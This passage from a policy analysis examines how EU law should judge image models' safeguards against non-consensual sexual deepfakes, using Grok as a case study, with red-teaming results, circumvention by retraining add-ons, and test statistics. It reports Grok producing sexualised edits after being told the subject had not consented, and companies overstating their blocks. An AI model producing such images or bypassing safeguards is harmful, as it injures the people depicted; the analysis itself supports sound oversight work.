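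There are good reasons not to put a number in the Act itself. Filters and the methods of defeating them change within months, while amending an EU law takes much longer. A failure rate of one in 10,000 attempts that looks impressive in 2026 might look careless by 2028. Providers would also be tempted to tune their models to a fixed test.

The same failure rate can also lead to very different amounts of harm. At one failure in 10,000, an app that receives 100 abusive requests a day would produce one prohibited picture about every 100 days, while a service that receives a million would produce 100 a day. The acceptable rate should probably be lower for the larger service, and lower for CSAM than for pictures of adults. A single limit would ignore both differences, and setting a separate limit for every combination would soon become unmanageable.

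A maximum of one in 10,000 also raises a moral objection. It would seem to allow providers to produce a certain number of fake nudes, and a woman shown in one might reasonably ask who had agreed to that. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a standard of adequacy also tolerates some failures, without specifying how many.

The best compromise may be for the guidelines to set a number that can show a provider's control is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. The Commission could state, for example, that it will normally regard a hosted image model as inadequate if more than one in 1,000 attempts succeed in a specified test. A provider with a worse result would know that it had to act, while one with a better result would still have to correct the weaknesses it learned about and do more if it reasonably could. The Commission could lower the number as filters improved, without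 asking Parliament to amend the Act. The number would also give courts a specific standard to consider, though they could still disagree with it.

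## What safeguards can do, and what changed at Grok

Whether one success in 1,000 attempts is a fair limit for an image model depends on what safeguards can achieve and what they cost. A provider can act at several points, from choosing training images to removing published ones. Researchers have carefully measured some of these safeguards. For others, the best evidence is what happened when X and xAI changed Grok during 2026.

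### Where a provider can stop a request

A stranger replies to the woman's wedding photograph and asks for a transparent bikini. The provider's first chance to stop him came months earlier, when it chose the model's training images. A model trained on few nude images draws nudes badly, whatever the user types. Cleaning the data also removes material that is illegal to possess. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train image models.

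Cleaning the training data does little to stop a model generating images of people in bikinis, because no provider would remove every beach photograph, and it can make the model worse at anatomy for medical users. It also costs much less before training than afterwards, when the provider may have to train the model again. xAI seems to have become less strict about the data it uses. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI originally told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 the rule had changed, and a person working on the image generator was told that labelling AI-generated nudes was fine. The account relies on former employees and other insiders, some anonymous, and xAI did not respond to it.

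A language model interprets a user's request, and the provider can train that model to refuse harmful ones. Refusal training blocks openly harmful requests and adds almost no computation, since the model has to process the request anyway. It works much less well against people who deliberately try to defeat it.

A separate classifier can also check the request before any picture exists. The simplest kind looks for particular words. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its filters checked for keywords such as "child", among other things. A word list is fast and takes little computing, but it misses requests that use other words and can block a parent who wants to brighten a picture of their child. A better classifier checks the words and the photograph together, which takes more computing. Checking the photograph alone would not reveal the problem here, because the woman is fully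 dressed in it.

Another classifier can compare the finished picture with the original and detect that a realistic person now has fewer clothes on, without having to infer what the stranger meant. This check happens after the provider has paid to generate the picture, and it makes the user wait a little longer. The classifier can't determine whether the woman consented, and it may misjudge a teenager's age. *SafeEditor* (2025) tests a way to reduce over-blocking, the refusal of lawful requests, by having a model repair the unsafe part of an image instead of withholding the whole picture. Repairing the wedding picture might restore the dress, which would protect the woman but wouldn't help a user with a legitimate reason for the edit.

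The provider can instead limit the feature or who can use it. If X had turned off the editing of other people's photographs in replies, the stranger's request would have failed however he worded it, but so would a friend's harmless request to remove a waiter from the background. Charging for the feature deters casual users and gives the company payment details that can help identify offenders, but it doesn't stop a stranger who pays.

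Monitoring accounts takes longer. A provider can look across each user's requests for patterns that no single request shows, and suspend users who repeatedly ask for prohibited pictures. But the first victims have already suffered by then, and the provider has to keep and inspect records of what people ask for.

The last safeguard is removing the picture. Platforms commonly find child abuse images by matching uploads against a database of known ones. As Siddiqui and colleagues point out, a newly edited picture doesn't automatically trigger a match, so somebody usually has to find and report it. Moderators must then agree that it breaks the rules. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that it reported a post to X as part of its work on non-consensual sexualisation and was told the post didn't violate X's policies.

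### Measured results for text

The most thorough measurements of safeguards concern text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check what users ask and what its Claude models answer. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model generates from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The output classifier checks each answer as Claude produces it and can stop it partway through.

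In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the system on automated circumvention attempts that they had kept out of the training data. Claude refused 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a single approach that extracted detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so a provider can't assume that it could match the prototype's robustness while refusing as few harmless requests as the later version.

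The added computing has since fallen sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every conversation using signals from the model's own computation, which takes very little extra computing, and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed one-fortieth of the computing of an earlier design, which itself needed about 50% more than the previous generation. If the 23.7% figure is a fair baseline, the added computing is now around 1%.

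In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found an approach that worked fully on all eight test questions. Expert testers outside the reward programme found one against a slightly earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic sells the models these systems protect, so everyone who worked on either paper's system had a reason to want it to look good, but they did publish this failure.

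An image provider probably couldn't match the 0.05% figure, because far more people have an innocent reason to change the clothes in a photograph than to ask for detailed help with nerve agents. The reduction in computing should carry over more easily, because it comes from giving most traffic a light check and only a little of it a thorough one.

### Measured results for image editing

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors with 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, in 11 categories including sexual content, violence and hate. Each system received every picture with each of nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 requests. Some instructions were neutral, such as to improve the picture's quality, some asked the system to hide sensitive content, and some had a harmful purpose.

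| System | Harmful requests it allowed | Harmless requests it blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini | 12.9% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image | 18.4% | 11.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen, through the company's service | 92.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen's downloadable model, without the service | 100% | 0% |

The results for Gemini and GPT Image show that ordinary commercial systems can stop most harmful edits. Alibaba's service uses the same underlying model as the downloadable version, so the small difference between those two rows comes from what the company added around the model. The gap of about 75 to 80 percentage points between Alibaba's service and both Gemini and GPT Image is much too large for a general limit of the technology to explain.

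These figures are limited because Yang and colleagues counted whether a system returned an edited picture, not whether the picture was harmful. They also tested small, older models from Google and OpenAI, and their results combine fake nudes with different risks. The rates probably overstate over-blocking in everyday use, because even the safe pictures came from sensitive categories. When the researchers tried 200 ordinary pictures, Gemini blocked only 3.6% of the harmless edits.

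Even a low rate of over-blocking can mean many refusals. If a service received a million editing requests a day, 30,000 of them abusive, a failure rate of 12.9% and over-blocking of 3.6% would mean that it stopped 26,130 abusive requests and let through 3,870, but also refused about 34,900 lawful ones. Most of the users refused would suffer only a small inconvenience, which is much less serious than the harm to a woman when a fake nude of her appears. A provider could also refuse fewer lawful requests by using its strictest filter only when an edit changes the body or clothing of someone who looks real.

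The benchmark also revealed an important weakness in Gemini and GPT Image, which responded much more to the instruction than to the picture and blocked fewer than a quarter of neutral edits to unsafe images. GPT Image blocked every use of one harmful instruction but allowed a third of the uses of another, although a moderation tool scored the two as equally risky. The researchers suspect GPT Image was reacting to particular words.

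*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) gives some idea of how well a check on finished pictures might work. The researchers collected public conversations with the @Grok account between 19 February and 27 March, and ran a freely available model on 50,041 that contained a Grok image. The model flagged 2,643 as cases in which a user had explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok had produced it. A researcher reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526.

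The model was therefore wrong about 1,117 conversations, or about 2.3% of those that weren't confirmed cases. xAI could have run a similar check before @Grok posted each picture, and could presumably have done better with a model trained for the purpose. The number of cases such a check would miss is less certain. In a sample of 200 conversations that three researchers labelled, the model recognised about 98% of the abusive requests, but it had already flagged half of the sample. One missed case among the other 100 would correspond to more than 400 in the whole collection.

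### Grok's changes and the retests

X and xAI changed Grok repeatedly after the surge of sexualised pictures at the turn of the year, and outsiders tested it after most of the changes.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies changed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 January | Limited @Grok's image generation to paying users and, according to xAI, blocked sexualised edits of real people there | Far fewer revealing pictures in public threads |
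| 14 January | Extended the block to the chatbot inside X, the app and the website, according to xAI; restricted some images by location | The app, chatbot and website still made such pictures in tests |
| By March | Refined the classifiers and retrained moderators | Public abuse continued at a lower level |
| By June | Ended free generation in the app's Imagine tab and improved the detection of clothing edits and minors | Grok still hosted explicit deepfakes of famous women |
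| August | Turned off nudification in Minnesota | More refusals of editing requests there |

The January changes clearly affected the public account. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the group's earlier count and found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of this drop must have come before X announced its block on the 14th. This fits xAI's statement to the Canadian regulator that it began blocking these edits on the 8th. However, Futurism reports that paying users could still undress people after the restriction to subscribers, so the company may have overstated how well the block worked at first. The paywall could also have changed the mix of requests by driving away people who only wanted to join in.

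AI Forensics and Wired found that Grok's app and website could still produce full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people it suspected were minors. PBS also reported that the restrictions hadn't stopped the standalone app from generating explicit images. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from the children's media charity Common Sense Media, covers the app, the website and @Grok, and rates Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" as of 22 January.

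Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports the most systematic test by journalists. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented scenarios in which the people in the pictures hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the full story. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the fall could be due to chance.

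In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined every time. Grok was therefore failing on requests that its competitors could easily recognise. Its competitors also fail sometimes, and Yang and colleagues got many harmful edits past Google's and OpenAI's image models.

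The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show that Grok was breaking American law. Some of the pictures may not have broken X's promise either. X had said it would block revealing edits in places where they were illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make them in the app, which isn't a malfunction if the filter was switched off in the United States. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes another gap, found by a reporter for The Verge who tested pictures of himself. Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, where he didn't need an account.

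In March X Corp. told the Commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok." The Commissioner replied that it was unclear which number had been halved, and that xAI had provided no figures for the app and website. X's claimed reduction seems smaller than the drop AI Forensics measured, but the two may have counted different things over different periods.

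The best independent figure for the following weeks comes from Fontana and colleagues, who confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the image conversations they analysed. Excluding 57 requests in which users said they were the person in the picture, the share is 2.94%. The cases continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share was slightly above 6%. This is a share of the pictures Grok made, not of attempts to get prohibited ones, so it doesn't show how often the filter failed. The share is not negligible, because even if @Grok was posting only a tenth as many images as in early January, 3% would be almost 1,500 a day.

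Reports in the spring and early summer suggest that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared. In April NBC News found dozens of sexualised pictures that users had made with Grok and shared on X within a month, according to NewsX. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a Wired investigation published in June. xAI removed the links Wired had uncovered. It had at least failed to find and delete existing pictures, though this doesn't by itself show that new requests were still succeeding.

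Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded on 11 June that the companies had introduced real safeguards but hadn't shown that they worked. He had recommended suspending Grok Imagine, the image model, until the companies could show this. They refused, but agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

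xAI disabled nudification for users in Minnesota when the state's ban took effect in August. eWeek reports that the company also recorded an increase of more than 10% in the moderation of image-editing requests from the state. xAI presented this in court as a burden, and some of the extra refusals probably did affect lawful pictures. But the change also shows that xAI could disable the capability in one state without withdrawing the whole image tool. Grok still had the capability almost seven months after the January announcement, though it may have mostly produced swimwear rather than nudity, since Minnesota's definition covers ordinary bikini edits. It is unclear whether xAI restored the feature after an appeals court suspended the law in October.

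### The safety team

xAI's team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Vergnolle attributes the xAI figure to internal documents, but Siddiqui and colleagues attribute it to two of the people they interviewed. xAI hasn't confirmed the figure.

The figure also leaves out other people who might have prevented the pictures. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. X had its own safety teams, and a small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety and the model's behaviour. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, X's teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, but struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. Three of the senior leaders announced in early December that they were leaving, a few weeks before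 the "Edit Image" button appeared. xAI began advertising more safety jobs after the scandal.

The person working on the image generator said that requests to undress people had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. This account rests on one person's recollection, but a post on X about such edits also received more than 27 million views in June 2025. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the companies' statement that they became aware of the problem on 28 December.

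Staffing doesn't determine how often a model fails, since even a small team can install a good filter, especially if it buys one. But it does limit how many new features a company can examine before launch, and the companies' own risk assessments had serious gaps. The Commissioner found that X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model but didn't add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, eight months after its release. xAI never assessed the @Grok account separately because it considered the account only another way to reach existing features. It also rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. Even a small team could have asked what would happen if thousands of users tried the same request on the same day, and might then have rated the risk differently.

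### Technical limits and company choices

A provider that keeps offering image generation can't guarantee that no prohibited picture will ever appear. But the evidence suggests that control is possible if it means making these pictures rare. In about a week, the companies cut the share of @Grok's pictures that were revealing by at least four-fifths while still offering image generation.

xAI appears to have chosen to leave the app less restricted than @Grok. It used the same image model for both and ran both on its own systems. If it could filter the public account by mid-January, it is hard to find a technical reason why the app still fulfilled two-thirds of the reporters' requests at the end of the month. There was a possible business reason, since sexual content was part of what the company was selling. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*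 (2026) covers claims by two states that this was deliberate, which no court has yet decided. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period in December.

Grok's continuing after a user has said that the person doesn't consent also looks more like xAI's choice than a technical limit. A provider can't usually know whether someone consented, but in the Reuters test the reporters had told Grok that the person didn't. A language model that can follow an argument about tax law can recognize that "I didn't ask her permission" means she hadn't agreed. xAI either hadn't trained Grok to refuse in that situation or had given it instructions that overrode that training.

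The same is true, to a lesser degree, of repeat offenders. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users, of whom 170 were responsible for more than half. The nine most active accounted for about 310, or roughly 34 each, counting only cases in the researchers' sample. If X had suspended every user immediately after their first confirmed picture, it would have prevented up to 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The real benefit would have been smaller, since detection takes time and people can open new accounts. But it is not difficult to build software that detects when one account has asked for dozens of these pictures.

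xAI's reports of child abuse material seem to have been poor for an equally mundane reason. In *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children found more than 90% of xAI's referrals unusable, because they almost always lacked key information. If the same proportion applied to the 70,000 or so reports that xAI cited in the Minnesota case, no more than about 7,000 would have been of any use to investigators.

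The slow response was also partly a choice. Musk said that when people trick Grok into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately", but the Commissioner found that the companies took more than ten days to introduce the main technical measures. A good filter takes time to build and test, but switching off the editing of real people's photographs in the meantime should have been much quicker. The Commissioner also thought that the companies could have included strong safeguards from the start at a comparable cost. He gave no calculation, but Anthropic's researchers found that safeguards for text needed little extra computing, which makes this plausible.

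Vergnolle argues that the companies deliberately removed or omitted Grok's guardrails to move fast, seem edgy and raise their market value. This seems right about much of what happened in January, but it doesn't explain every failure. X and xAI say some users worked hard to defeat the safeguards, and any filter that people attack in large numbers will need repairs. The 3% that remained in the spring probably includes some of these cases, along with requests that a better-run company would have caught. Nobody outside xAI can say how many belong to each group.

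Some judgements are also difficult for people. The three researchers who labelled the 200 Grok conversations agreed on most of them, but sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, whether that was the same person as in the original, and whether the picture was intimate. A classifier can't be more accurate than the definition it is meant to apply. To reduce disputes, a provider can set a stricter rule and refuse any edit that makes a real person's clothing more revealing, as X said it had done for the Grok account.

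Refusing all such edits also means the provider largely doesn't have to know whether the woman at the wedding agreed. But it shuts out people who did agree, such as a patient who wants to see how her breast might look after reconstruction. xAI could serve her through a separate tool that checks who she is and records her consent, but that would cost more to run than a filter, and she would have to trust the company with her identity and a photograph of her body.

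## Where a provider's control ends

A provider that runs its own model can refuse a request, close an account and fix a filter. It has less control when another company builds a product on the model, or when a user bypasses the safeguards. It has the least control when it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and alter.

| Case | Before release | During use | After a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
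| Another company's product | Vet the company and agree terms | Filter every request, often without knowing who the end user is | Fix the filter, or cut the company off |
| A user who defeats the safeguards | Hire people to attack the system | Look for repeated attempts | Close the weakness and suspend the account |
| Open weights that strangers alter | Choose the training data, test how easily retraining undoes the safeguards, or keep the weights private | Almost nothing | Publish a better version and ask hosts to remove altered copies |

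### Products built on another company's model

Suppose a small company sells an app that puts people's photographs on greeting cards and sends each request to xAI's model. xAI can still filter the requests, because they all pass through its computers. But it knows less than it would on X, where the group could tell that the stranger hadn't posted the wedding photograph himself. The app's maker may know who its customers are, but it can't retrain the model.

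Under the EU ban, the app's maker is its provider and needs adequate safeguards of its own. xAI might argue that the ban doesn't cover it, because the ban applies to AI systems and xAI supplies only a model. According to the AI Act's original preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. But the argument looks weak if xAI also supplies filters and standing instructions. xAI would also keep what the European Parliament and Council call "effective control", much as it does on its own website, so its safeguards could include tracking misuse.

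The Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, divide duties between companies more explicitly. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The ban on image systems has no comparable rule, so xAI could know that its filter missed a certain kind of edit and not have to warn the greeting-card company.

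Many downstream products seem to have weak safeguards. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could produce non-consensual nudes. Their developers present the apps as a way to amuse friends. If several of the apps use the same hosted model, its provider could fix them all at once. In their policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want apps to disclose which models they use, which would help victims complain to the right provider.

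An app's maker can cause a model to produce harmful text without changing the model. The maker of a companion app might instruct a general-purpose chatbot to keep users talking as long as possible, and may be the only one who knows that a particular user is 13. The model's provider could still train the model to respond properly when any user mentions suicide.

### Users who defeat the safeguards

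Under Recital 12, a provider has to plan for foreseeable circumvention that doesn't require significant technical modification, so it can't escape the EU ban merely by showing that users got round its filter. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued before the law passed that a system should stay lawful if users can bypass its safeguards only "with considerable effort", because no provider can rule out circumvention entirely. The two positions are largely compatible, since a filter that takes considerable effort to defeat will often be adequate.

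The effort needed to get round a filter can change. Suppose a skilled attacker spends 200 hours finding a method and describes it on a forum, where 5,000 people copy it to make one picture each, taking two minutes. The total is about 367 hours, or less than five minutes per picture. The provider could fairly say on the first day that its filter was hard to defeat, but not a week later. It makes more sense to ask how much effort the next user needs.

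For a hosted model, the ban's duty to correct misuse could mean closing the weakness that allowed it, checking that the weakness doesn't return in the next version, and finding the accounts that used it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also want users to be able to report weaknesses to the provider. They note that people discuss new methods of misuse in forums, which a provider can also read.

Users remain responsible too, and a business that defeats a lawful system's safeguards in order to make prohibited material breaks the ban itself.

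### Models that anyone can download

After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can't see what people ask of it, update their copies or suspend their access. There are good reasons to release one anyway. Researchers can examine it, and a surgeon can show a patient how her breast might look after reconstruction without sending her photograph to an outside company.

Outsiders have altered such models on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on the sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. It identified almost 35,000 variants made to depict particular people, mostly women, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Download counts don't measure how many pictures people made, since one person might make thousands with a variant and another none.

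The developer therefore has to do most of its work before release. It can remove nude images from the training data, which is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, but loosened the filter in the next version after users complained. A developer can also pay testers to try to restore the blocked ability before deciding whether to publish the weights, or it can release most of the model and offer photo editing only on its own computers.

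Open-source developers have no general exemption from the EU ban. But a developer that publishes only the weights can argue, more plausibly than xAI could, that it hasn't placed a system on the market. If that argument succeeds, the ban might not cover the release of models like Alibaba's downloadable Qwen, which, unaltered, fulfilled every harmful request in Yang and colleagues' tests.

### A small change to a downloaded model

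Suppose a developer publishes an image editor with an interface, so it is clearly a system. In tests, it fulfils one in 1,000 requests to undress someone. A hobbyist then spends an evening training an add-on file, about 1% of the model's size, that raises the rate to 900 in 1,000. The hobbyist shares the file, and other people can load it with one click.

If people need a "significant technical modification" to get these pictures, the altered editor's outputs don't count against the original developer. The law doesn't define the phrase, and there are at least four ways to measure significance.

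| Measure | In this example | Does it count as significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the change | 1% of the model | Probably not |
| Work needed to make it | One evening | Arguable |
| Work for the next user | One click | No |
| Effect on the outputs | From 0.1% to 90% | Yes |

Measuring the effect would make the phrase almost useless. The weaker the original safeguard, the easier it is to remove, but removing it always has a large effect, so even a developer with a token safeguard would escape. Size isn't a good guide either, because a tiny change can restore a dangerous ability. (For a different purpose, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. The hobbyist would be nowhere near that.)

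The thing to measure is the work someone has to do on the system as the developer released it, which also best fits the word "requiring". The next user's click shouldn't be the measure, because it loads something the developer never released. An authority that reads the bans narrowly would probably treat any retraining as significant. I think the better reading is that an evening's work with free tools isn't significant, because a developer can easily foresee it and test for it.

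On that reading, the developer wouldn't automatically break the ban. It would comply if its safeguards were reasonable and adequate, which they might be if it had cleaned the training data and tested how well the model withstood retraining. The hobbyist is in a worse position because they offered other people a system whose purpose is to make prohibited material. The Commission could settle much of this in its final guidelines.

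### Whether the developer should answer for altered copies

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann say that if a third party builds on a model and removes its safeguards, that party should be liable and the ban should apply to the new system. The German lawyers who analysed criminal liability for CSAM likewise placed it mainly on whoever modified a model last. This is partly a matter of fairness, because the developer didn't choose what the third party did. Also, a developer that is liable however careful it was gains little by being careful, and may stop publishing models altogether. Ireland supported a ban during the negotiations but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

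The opposing argument is that the developer chose to give up control and should bear the foreseeable results. Suppose a weakness leads to 1,000 fake nudes a day. A hosted provider that fixes it in two days has allowed 2,000. If people keep using the same weakness in a downloaded model for two years, they make 730,000. Under Recital 12, the release strategy affects which corrections are reasonable, so a developer that can't recall its model has less to do after a report. A company could therefore reduce its duties by publishing the weights. The victim may also have nobody else to sue, because whoever altered the model is often anonymous.

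This is a strong argument for requiring more care before an irreversible release, but it doesn't justify making the developer liable for everything that follows. Such liability would probably end the release of capable image models, including the one the surgeon uses. AlgorithmWatch's position already depends on the developer having adequate safeguards, and for an open-weight model "adequate" could include withstanding cheap attempts to remove them.

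The disagreement would then mostly be about a technical question, whether developers can build safeguards that withstand a determined hobbyist. If they can, they can publish their models and leave responsibility for the rest with the people who alter them. If every safeguard fails within an evening, they have to decide whether to release that ability at all. Recital 12 protects the development of such capabilities, but a developer can build a model without publishing it.

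### Where people make the pictures

Using an open model no longer requires much technical skill. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, lets people run them in a browser through pages called Spaces. AI Forensics counted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces there in July 2026. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT generally refuse such requests.

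AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) also measured what people asked for, partly by creating its own Spaces. It found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those (about 61% of all requests monitored) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It also found that 6.7% targeted a minor. The figures cover users of some image tools, not everyone on Hugging Face, but they leave little doubt about the demand for sexualised images. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation.

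Hugging Face can still control a copy of a model running in a Space after the model's developer no longer can. It could require a filter on every public Space that edits photographs of people. For now it seems to rely heavily on reports. When journalists sent it the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited AI Forensics' results in a letter to the company on 30 July.

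The October audit by Shultz and colleagues looked at a different part of the trade. Of the 50 members of the European Parliament it linked to deepfake pornography, only eight, all women, had manipulated images that were still online. For 22 members, it found "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing app beside the politician's biography or portrait. Many other results were old search entries, such as those Google still returned for ten members from CFAKE, a site that authorities had seized in June.

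The headline figure of 50 therefore shouldn't be read as a count of people with fake nudes in circulation. The researchers may also have missed pictures on sites outside the 200 they searched, or in private chats. The audit doesn't identify which models made the pictures, so it can't show how many came from open models. Its clearest evidence is about distribution. The sites were small, many were outside the EU, and some helped visitors make new pictures of a named woman as well as view existing ones.

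### Duties on app stores, hosts and payment firms

Shultz and colleagues propose requiring app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain name registrars to check whom they do business with. They also want search engines to remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. They would extend the EU's ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models.

These companies are easier to find than an anonymous app maker, and some of them profit from the apps. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom Is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, that people downloaded undressing tools 483 million times from Apple's store alone, and that the tools earned more than $122 million. At about 25 cents per download, even a modest cost or the loss of a sales channel could make some of the tools unprofitable.

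An app store can test an app before listing it and can remove it from search results on millions of phones at once. The European Commission considers app stores "often the main way users access these apps". Face-swapping apps are harder to check than apps that advertise undressing, because a reviewer has to try prohibited requests to discover the problem. A host can inspect what it runs, but a domain registrar typically sees little beyond the domain name and the customer's details.

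Payment firms have a lot of power but little information about individual pictures. In 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban models made to depict real people, and similar pressure led the games site itch.io to hide its adult games from search, including legal ones. If a payment firm risks a penalty for serving one illegal customer and loses almost nothing by dropping ten legal ones, it will tend to drop them all.

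The "failure to prevent" liability that Shultz and colleagues favour could limit this problem if legislators drafted it carefully. Under Britain's Bribery Act, a company is liable if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A payment firm could similarly defend itself by showing that it had checked its customers and acted on credible reports. Giving legal businesses a right to appeal would also help.

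### Whether strict duties push people towards open models

A strict duty on xAI or Google might just send users to a Hugging Face Space or an undressing app. This happened to some extent after Civitai's ban. The news site 404 Media reported that users had moved about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That would be roughly one in seven of the almost 35,000 variants in *Deepfakes on Demand*, but the two counts used different methods, and users probably saved the most popular models first.

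A strict duty on a large provider can reduce harm even if some of the misuse moves elsewhere. Suppose people make a million fake nudes a month with the provider's model, and the duty stops 950,000 of them. If one in five of the blocked pictures is made elsewhere instead, the total still falls to 240,000. More generally, the duty reduces harm as long as m × h is less than 1, where m is the share of blocked pictures that moves and h is how many times as much harm each of those does as before. In this example, the pictures that moved would have to be more than five times as harmful as before to outweigh the benefit.

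Images made with unmoderated tools might be worse in some respects. They are more likely to show full nudity, and a person running a model at home leaves no account for the police to trace. But a picture made at home doesn't automatically appear under a post by the woman it depicts, in front of her friends and colleagues.

I haven't seen a good estimate of m for Grok. The January surge suggests that many people used it because it was easy and others were doing it, and they seem less likely to look for another tool. Spaces weaken that argument because they also work in a browser. Researchers could learn more by checking whether visits from Minnesota to other undressing tools rose after xAI disabled the feature there in August. A rise would be a better reason to extend the duties to the companies hosting those tools than to drop xAI's.

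## What evidence would show adequate control

Whichever company owes the duty, somebody eventually has to judge whether it has met it. The provider of an image editor would have to show four things:

- few attempts to get a prohibited picture succeed, even when people try hard;
- the safeguards refuse only a tolerable number of lawful requests;
- the company notices failures and corrects them quickly;
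- all of this stays true after the company updates the model or its filters.

Providers often offer weaker evidence. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes a letter that lawyers for X and xAI sent on 6 March 2026 to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse. The letter mentions "stringent technical safeguards" and input filters, but a list like that doesn't show whether a filter stops 99.9% of abusive requests or 20%. A policy document is weaker still, because it describes only what the company wants to happen. In mid-January X declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, as Conger and colleagues report, about a week after Grok had posted millions of sexualised pictures.

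Critics can also rely on too little evidence. One horrifying picture shows that a system can fail, but not how often, since it may have taken three attempts to produce or three million. It does refute a claim that failure is impossible, which mattered in Amsterdam.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a prohibited picture and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, but they can't conclude that it is zero. For any test with no failures, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

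| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Prohibited pictures per million real attempts, at that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

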